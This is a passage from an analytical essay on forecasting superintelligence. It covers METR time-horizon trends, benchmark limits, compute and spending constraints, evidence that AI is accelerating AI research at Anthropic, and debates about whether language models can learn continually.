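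The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that there is a more basic problem. Nobody knows whether ten points of AI ability are the same amount of improvement at the top of a scale as at the bottom, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. A small rise in a score might reflect a huge gain in ability, or the other way round. If so, a benchmark can show which of two models is better but not by how much, and a straight line on the chart is weak evidence that ability is growing steadily.

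Different versions of the same index can give different measures of past progress. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which probably includes more tasks for agents. On that version, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. When outsiders converted the same results to Epoch AI's scale, the model was on trend.

A single score also hides uneven progress. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Its overall score was 166, though Epoch AI has elsewhere put it at 169, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

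The index is still useful for noticing a change of pace. If the best score stays level for two years, something is wrong with the forecast, and if it rises by 30 points in one year, the forecaster should probably move the forecast to an earlier date. But a forecaster can get a date from the index only by connecting it to a measure with a meaningful target, usually the time horizon, and the forecast then has the time horizon's problems as well.

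### Tasks that a computer can grade

METR and most other benchmark makers need tasks with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Companies need the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so the tests contain a lot of the kind of work models train hardest on. A trend in test scores might be quite accurate and still be of little use for predicting how well models will do jobs in which nobody can quickly check the result.

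There is good evidence that this matters. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR has found that the agents it tests do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks part of it. In November 2026, METR included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier the models were all clearly below it.

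Epoch AI tried something similar with its own office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures published by OpenAI from its own research staff. Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running models. A success rate near 50% on tasks of about three hours suggests a time horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with METR's figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The difference is nearly four doublings, or a little over a year of progress at METR's current rate.

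*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure this gap. It compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that Naam estimates from the same models' ECI scores. According to Faisal, Naam finds real-world horizons at 80% reliability of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The ECI-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

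If that gap is constant, it delays the forecast but doesn't invalidate it. A factor of 33 is five doublings. At the fast rate, that moves the forecast date for a career-length task from the end of 2029 to mid-2031, and also requiring 80% reliability moves it to the second half of 2032. At the slow rate, the same two corrections move the date from mid-2033 to 2038, which is outside the ten years.

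But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts suggest. This objection is more serious, because if ability at real work has its own, slower trend, a forecaster can't correct the date by adding a fixed number of doublings and has to extend the slower curve instead. Four months of data are too little to fit that curve. Naam's estimates also rest on a conversion from the ECI, and he addresses the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead.

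METR's work outside software gives some support to the other side. It found similar exponential growth in other subjects, starting from different levels, and METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Since a superintelligence has to be better than people at nearly everything, its arrival date depends on the subjects where AI lags most. If AI is a thousand times behind in a subject, it needs ten doublings to catch up, which would take three years at the fast rate and almost six at the slow one.

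Better tests will be hard to make. According to one reply in a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, researchers spent several years of combined work just timing people on METR's earlier tasks, and still didn't finish. The effort probably grows exponentially as tasks get longer. Few real jobs of more than 16 hours are self-contained, so longer test tasks are also less like real work.

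### When will the curve bend?

Nothing grows exponentially forever. Bacteria in a dish double until they run out of food, and then their population levels off, tracing an S-curve. Early on, an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so critics can reasonably ask how anyone knows that AI progress isn't following an S-curve.

On the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as at the start. At 20% it is 80% as fast, so a doubling time of 131 days would have stretched to about 164. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs up to 161 days, so a slowdown of that size would be only just visible when the horizon was little more than two doublings from the ceiling. With a horizon of 40 hours today, the data can't rule out a ceiling of a few hundred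 hours.

METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowing. Without a slowdown to fit, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

A critic who says "it's an S-curve" is probably right, but that doesn't establish when growth will level off. It might do so at a working month or at a million years. To dispute a forecast for 2030, the critic has to give a reason to expect growth to slow before then. Human ability is not an obvious point for that to happen. Progress in chess programs did not slow when they reached the level of the best players, and they are now far beyond it.

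But the critic can give a probability that the trend will fail instead of naming a year. If the trend has a 10% chance of stopping in any given year, the chance that it lasts long enough to reach a career-length task is about 68% at the fast rate, which needs 3.7 years, and 47% at the slow rate, which needs 7.2. If the yearly chance of stopping is 25%, these fall to 34% and 13%. A critic who wants to get below 10% on these grounds alone has to think the trend is very fragile. Doubting that a long horizon would amount to superintelligence seems to me the better argument.

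There is at least one reason to expect some slowing soon. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, attributes the fast recent growth to reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 50 without buying more chips, by moving resources over from pretraining. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. The analysis predicted that this limit would slow progress in 2026 or 2027 but still gave a median of three years to AGI. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no clear slowing yet.

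### How long can the growth be paid for?

A better way to predict the bend is to look at what drives the curve. Of the four drivers Todd identifies, pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking all use computing power directly. The fourth, the software that turns models into agents, also uses a lot of it when companies run many agents at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year spending grows 2.5-fold, chips improve 1.5-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold. Together, these rates increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year, a doubling every 3.4 months. That is very close to the current doubling time of the horizon, though the match may be a coincidence.

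Spending is the easiest of these to project, and it can't keep growing at this rate for ten years. Revenue can pay for it for a while. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Investors are also willing to help pay. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was then about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune. If it starts growing again, at 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about $2 trillion by late 2030, more than any company takes in today, and over $450 trillion by late 2036, several times the output of the world economy.

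Unless AI makes the economy grow enormously, spending on it has to slow down no later than the early 2030s. It could easily slow sooner if investors lose patience.

Electricity leads to a similar date. Bouchard's figure of five times the world's electricity, from the previous section, assumes a very large increase in reinforcement learning with no improvement in method. Much smaller increases would also be a problem. Suppose a company trains its best model at a site that uses one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. If its computing power grows fourfold a year and its chips do 1.5 times as much work per unit of energy each year, it needs 2.7 times as much electricity every year. It would need about 50 gigawatts after four years, roughly a tenth of what the United States uses on average, and about 360 gigawatts after six. Companies can spread training over many sites,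 but they would still need new power stations and lines, which usually take years to build.

Chips are already getting scarcer relative to demand. Todd writes that the price of computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, so a fixed budget bought 1.4 times as much each year, but that the price rose by 30% in the first months of 2026. The rise is partly good news for AI companies, since it suggests that customers find their models worth paying for. If prices stayed high, though, the companies would have to increase their spending even faster to stay on trend.

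It is harder to predict when data will run out. The supply of human writing to train on is limited, but reinforcement learning produces new data whenever a model attempts a task. The limit then is the supply of good tasks, especially outside mathematics and code. The people who make training tasks have much the same trouble as METR, and they need far more tasks.

None of these limits would stop progress. If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at their present rates, effective computing power would still multiply by 4.5 a year, which is about 62% of the current pace on a logarithmic scale. If the horizon follows the slower trend, doubling every seven months, and then slows to 62% of that pace at the end of 2030, it reaches a career-length task around the end of 2034 instead of in mid-2033. If it slows to a third of its old pace, the date moves to 2038. The larger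 slowdown could well happen, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms and would find fewer of them if it stopped growing.

This is why some forecasts give the next few years a higher chance per year than later years. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence an 8% chance in each year from 2027 to 2030, while computing power is still growing fast, and 3% in each year after that. The chance by the end of 2036 is about 40%, compared with 57% if every year had an 8% chance. If 2031 begins without superintelligence, the period of fastest growth will be over and the chance for the next ten years will be only 26%, so the forecaster shouldn't simply move every date back by five years.

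Todd thought in the spring that if the trends just continued, they would probably produce something like AGI in three to four years, before most of these limits would matter much. Anyone who gives a median in the late 2030s has to expect either a long period of slower growth or a large gap between test results and superintelligence. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR thinks has begun at Anthropic, the growth might need less money and fewer chips than these calculations assume.

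### If people decide to slow down

All these dates also assume that governments and companies will let the trend continue. They could stop it long before a shortage of electricity would, for example by limiting the size of training runs, refusing permits for data centres, or agreeing not to train more capable models until they know how to control them.

A two-year halt could delay superintelligence by more or less than two years. If factories kept making chips and researchers kept improving algorithms, a company could make up some of the lost progress as soon as the halt ended. If the rules also covered research, or if investors left, the delay could be much longer. With a doubling time of seven months, a delay of exactly two years would move the career-length task from mid-2033 to mid-2035, still within the ten years. A permanent limit would make the projected date meaningless.

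Forecasters can't estimate the chance of a halt from the curve, because the data come from a period when nobody seriously tried to slow the leading companies down. A strong trend might even make a halt more likely, since governments may react to the same chart that forecasters rely on.

AI companies treat whether to pursue rapid self-improvement as an open question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also stated that whether and how to proceed with rapid self-improvement must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices".

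## How AI that speeds up AI research changes the forecast

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at roughly the same rate. That may no longer be true of AI, because AI now does part of the research. Better models help researchers find improvements sooner, and developers build those improvements into the next models, which help more. Most forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two depend on this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement.

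So far, people are still in charge of AI research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably grow more slowly than the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run.

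### What makes the loop speed up or fade

Each improvement in AI adds to the research effort available for the next one, because a better model does more of the work. It also makes the next improvement harder, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. If effort grows faster than difficulty, each improvement comes sooner than the last. Otherwise, the speedup fades and progress again depends on hiring and the supply of chips.

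Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace of software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is the total research work done by people and AI together, and *C* is the computing power available for it. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Doubling *L* alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the pace, a company can double both inputs or raise *L* alone about 3.5-fold.

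If every doubling of AI's efficiency also doubles the research work AI can do, while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, doublings speed up only if each needs less than 1.46 times as much research as the one before. At 1.3 times, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, so if the first takes six months, the tenth takes about two. At 1.6 times, the tenth takes about 13 months. Nobody knows the true number well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.46. More chips for experiments would raise this break-even point, so even this loop depends partly on money and electricity.

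### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, doing about the work of two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic invited them while preparing to go public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), published in Deccan Chronicle. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

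*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also wrote that it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. So the public data are compatible with almost no acceleration.

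The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster by comparison.

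A single jump in progress would be a poor basis for a forecast, so it matters whether the acceleration will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and then went back to its old pace. Data on released models alone could support that reading. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. However, METR had only those models' scores, and neither asked to try the models nor got the chance.

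METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of this.

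Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding was also redacted.

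The hidden evidence may not be stronger than the published evidence, though Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it is. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

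Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report for August, the company described the speedup from AI as significant but still less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This agreement is somewhat reassuring about the calculation, but it isn't an independent measurement because both sides used Anthropic's data.

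### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

Doubling overall progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates the labor uplift this requires, meaning the factor by which AI speeds up the work of human researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as AI being as useful to the company as having its technical staff get four hours of work done in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even that level with Mythos.

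Cotra first separates software from hardware. A model's effective computing power is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. METR found no unusual growth in the computing power used for training, so better methods must account for the whole speedup. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

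The second step separates the contribution of researchers from that of experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. She also assumes computing power for experiments has stayed on its old trend. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster then requires a researcher speedup of 2 to 3 squared, or 4 to 9 times. With Greenblatt's exponents, it would be about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

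The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, hiring and extra computing power grew just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Now researchers are using up ideas two or three times as fast, while hiring continues much as before. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift must keep growing to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift has to be about 10.

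She calls this figure very uncertain, in large part because of the squaring. The table shows what her first two steps give for several of METR's numbers if AI is responsible for 80% of each speedup and better methods previously supplied half of all progress.

| Overall speedup | Speedup due to AI | Speedup of software progress | Labor uplift needed, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR would not be surprised) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
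| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (METR's main analysis) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 3 (METR would not be surprised) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

METR's range for overall progress is 1.3 to 3, so the high end is a little over twice the low end. When the same range is converted to labor uplift, the high end is eight times the low end.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This would speed up research much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people in large teams get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. To make a researcher ten times as fast, AI would have to remove nine-tenths of the time from the whole job, including reading, discussion and deciding what to try next. If it did half of the job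 instantly and had no effect on the other half, the researcher would work only twice as fast.

Cotra argues that this uplift could compound in the future, as faster researchers produce better models sooner and those models make the researchers faster again. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the uplift is around 10 and that the loop is on the accelerating side of its break-even point.

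### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

From METR's findings, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is responsible for a speedup of 1.7 (80% of METR's 1.9, as calculated in the table above), which they say is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speedup that large in November 2026 at under 4%. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz himself was less surprised, and points out that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

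The group then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

| Method | What the forecasters extend or assume | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | The speedup that staff report continues to grow exponentially | Mid-2028 |
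| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone, without extra chips, leads to runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model | Only simulated futures with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

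Most of the methods use the same few sets of data, so the agreement between their dates is weaker than it looks. Several start from METR's estimate, and one extends a chart of automation that Anthropic published itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish three measures, including the share of research that AI performs. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data and got Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. If Anthropic's figures are too high, all of these dates are too early.

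The forecasts could also be too late. The research-taste, labor-uplift and automation methods leave out any further speedup from AI itself, and including it would give earlier dates.

The full model does include it. The group runs the model many times with different values for the unknown quantities, discards the simulations that don't match METR's estimate, and looks at when SAR arrives in the rest. When the group also requires a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR comes later, because the remaining simulations usually have slower growth. This is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model is basically right. But the model had given METR's result a very low probability, so the remaining simulations come from the edge of what the group had thought possible. The model itself may be wrong, in which case the February 2027 date doesn't mean much. Lifland and colleagues looked for what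 had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

All of them now expect SAR in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The TED-AI forecast depends on the further assumption that an AI that is superhuman at AI research will soon master nearly everything else, and METR's assessment contains no evidence on that.

### AI or more chips?

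Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by late November he had changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that forecasters have overlooked an ordinary explanation for much of the acceleration: Anthropic's researchers got more computing power for experiments.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a finished model, but not in the computing power used to test ideas beforehand. Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for these tests stayed on trend. Tadepalli thinks this is very unlikely, because a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more computing power for testing their ideas.

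In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even without help from AI. That is about a quarter of the increase METR measured. In his follow-up a week later, Tadepalli supposes that Anthropic expanded its research compute in proportion to the labor uplift. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the company gives them *K* times the compute, software progress speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*.

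This lowers the uplift that METR's figures require from 6, the result of Cotra's first two steps, to 2.4, because the 2.4-fold speedup in software progress no longer has to be squared. The 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI is also split 55 to 45 between AI and computing power, which leaves 44% for AI and 36% for computing power. The remaining 20% is what METR had already attributed to other causes.

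Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it more than doubled its research compute relative to trend. Doing so would have meant buying many more chips or taking them from customers and training runs. The more chips it moved, the more it would have given up elsewhere, so it may well have stopped short of *K*. And if Anthropic added chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI arguably caused that part of the acceleration too.

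Whether the growth can continue matters more for a forecast. A company can move chips into research for a while, but after that its research compute can grow only as fast as its total compute. If Tadepalli is right, the loop is weaker than Cotra's arithmetic suggests and sooner reaches the limits on spending and electricity that already apply to the ordinary trend.

### Twelve times or 1.3 times?

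Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff. The company ran informal Slack polls in which employees chose emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. The average speedup reported in October 2026 was about 12 times. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence. Cotra noted that it was surprisingly close to her estimate of 10, and Tadepalli's earlier explainer also used it.

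Tadepalli objects that people who really believed such figures would make very strange choices. If AI makes every researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment compute, before giving up its best models. The 98% comes from treating a team that works twice as fast as equal to a team four times as large, so that a sevenfold speedup is worth 49 times the staff. The 91% comes from Greenblatt's formula, in which a sevenfold increase in *L* exactly offsets a cut in *C* to 7^(−0.55/0.45), or about 9% of its original value. At Cotra's tenfold uplift, the company should be willing to lose 99% of its researchers or 94% of its experiment compute. Tadepalli suspects that few people at Anthropic would agree to either.

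OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind and published the results on 18 November. Tadepalli gives the main figures. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to keep using frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The same formulas convert these answers into uplifts of 1.34 and 1.29. An uplift of about 1.3 would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher, but not by that much.

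The survey doesn't measure total uplift, because the answers leave out whatever researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2, a capable coding assistant that OpenAI released in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 alone made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total would be about 2, which is still far below 12. The survey also covers most of the period in which METR found the acceleration. A better defense of the figure of 12 is that Anthropic's researchers may get more out of their models than OpenAI's do, or may have better models. A median also hides the few people who gain most, and they may be the ones whose work matters most.

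Self-reports deserve some suspicion anyway. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's assessment in eight hours with AI and thinks it would otherwise have taken a full working week. That is a fivefold speedup on one task, and he admits he might be tempted to report the same figure for all his work. He also suspects that wording matters, because someone who happily reports being 12 times as productive might not claim the equivalent, being 1,100% more productive. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, from February, and thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were phrased.

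Two changes of assumption remove most of the gap between 10 and 1.3. If METR's figure with all developers' models included, 1.4, replaces 1.9, the second row of the uplift table gives 2.7. If experiment compute also grows in step with the uplift, 2.7 falls to 1.6. Both changes are reasonable, but neither is certain. The published evidence therefore doesn't show whether AI has made researchers ten times as fast or perhaps one and a half times as fast. SAR might be months away if the higher figure is right, but if the lower one is, AI is a very good research tool and the forecasts for 2027 are probably wrong.

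### Google DeepMind's return

If AI's help with research were now the main source of progress, the companies with the best internal models should be increasing their lead. Tadepalli had expected this and thought of AI as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Six months before he wrote, Google DeepMind's best public model was far behind theirs. By late November, Google DeepMind had Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, which did extremely well on benchmarks. It presumably had weaker AI assistance than its rivals while it was catching up. Its own measurements of research automation also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

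This is decent evidence that a company can still gain ground quickly by other means, such as chips, talent or a good idea, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up Anthropic. Tadepalli concedes that Google DeepMind probably still trails in the models it uses internally, and the size of that gap can't be judged from public models. AI might also be speeding up all three companies by similar amounts, in which case they would still look fairly evenly matched from outside.

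### Is this scaling or a breakthrough?

A forecast based on the loop starts on the scaling side of the dilemma. Lifland and colleagues extend trends from LLMs, and their dates for SAR assume that LLM methods will keep improving until AI can do AI research better than people. After that, the forecast can move to the breakthrough side, since the AI doing the research might make whatever breakthrough is still missing.

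The forecast still depends on the first stage of the loop working. If LLMs stay good at running experiments but poor at choosing them, the loop will speed up only the easier part of research. METR's estimate is a weak measure of the whole loop because it covers well-specified tasks, and choosing what to investigate is not well specified.

Even so, a modest but lasting speedup would matter over ten years. A company that progressed at 1.9 times its 2024–25 rate until late 2036, without accelerating further, would make 19 years of progress at the old rate in ten years. At 1.4 times, it would make 14. Both cases require computing power to keep growing, which is doubtful after the early 2030s. Forecasters also risk counting the speedup twice. METR's latest doubling time for the time horizon, 3.6 months, comes from a period when AI was already helping with research, so a forecast that extends that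 trend already includes some of the speedup.

Faster research can also raise the odds of a breakthrough. The earlier example, which came to 28% in total, assumed a 20% chance of a breakthrough within ten years if LLM methods failed. If AI doubled the pace of the search, that chance would rise to 40% and the total to 46%. But this holds only if finding a breakthrough is mostly a matter of trying enough ideas. If it depends on someone thinking of a new question, running ten times as many experiments may hardly help.

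## What language models are said to lack

AI can drive its own improvement only if it learns to do all of AI research, including the parts that LLMs now do badly. Critics who think LLM methods will never get that far usually say that LLMs can't learn on the job, need far too many examples, don't understand the physical world, can't abstract reliably or can't think of anything really new. Most of these criticisms look weaker at the end of 2026 than they did at the start, but none has gone away.

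### Learning on the job

Unlike people, an LLM doesn't get better at a job by doing it, because its developers stop changing its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) when they release it. In 2025 Patel called this a "huge huge problem" and didn't expect a solution within a few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Sutskever agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

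Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that the problem comes from the way LLMs work. His main example is a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout. It starts by moving at random, adjusts its weights as it plays, and is very good after a million adjustments. Suppose a developer trains an LLM-style network to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then freezes the network's weights. The frozen network may copy how the program plays at a given stage. But to copy how the program keeps improving, it would have to work out, without changing its own weights, what the program's weights would be after a million adjustments. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and that the only way to get the result of a million learning steps is to run them.

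He thinks the same is true of imitating people. An LLM can imitate someone who has spent a month studying a branch of mathematics, because its training data include the writing of such people, but it can't imitate the process by which that person would build a new field over the next several years.

Developers hope to overcome this by giving models better memories, either through a longer context window (the text a model can take into account at once) or through notes the model keeps in files. Byrnes doesn't think this is enough, and he proposes a test that nobody has run. Researchers would train an LLM on text with linear algebra and everything that builds on it removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it to go beyond them.

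Byrnes predicts the LLM would fail. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, a reader must already understand matrices and matrix multiplication. An LLM has only one pass through a fixed number of layers to make sense of the page before producing the next word. It can write notes to itself, but those notes are just more text about things it doesn't understand.

A commenter replies that writing removes the limit on the number of steps. A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words can take up to a million sequential steps, because each word it writes goes back in at the first layer. However, only the word goes back in there, and one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits. The commenter concedes that today's models would fail Byrnes's test, but thinks reinforcement learning could teach later ones to write explanations that they can absorb quickly.

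ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, tests a modest version of this kind of learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, puts an agent into a small turn-based game with no instructions. The agent has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup.

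The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with the adapted one. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. So a good part of what had looked like an inability to learn came from losing earlier reasoning, which fairly ordinary software could fix.

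Much smaller systems can do this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an openly available model on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

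These results don't refute Byrnes's argument, because the games use only simple ideas, such as objects and counting, that any model already has. Working out which button turns a wheel is much easier than developing linear algebra from nothing. But the results show that a frozen model with good notes can learn how a small, unfamiliar world works, and many jobs may not require much more than that. Byrnes himself thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new.

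Developers could also let the weights change after release. The usual worry is that new learning overwrites old. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes evidence that networks often keep most of what they seem to have forgotten, and that retraining only the output layers can recover it. A network that has already learned a lot may also become worse at learning more, a problem called loss of plasticity. Commenters on Byrnes's post point to work by the company Sakana, which trained one network to turn a document directly into a small set of weight changes for another. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, though he expects somebody to invent that sooner or later.

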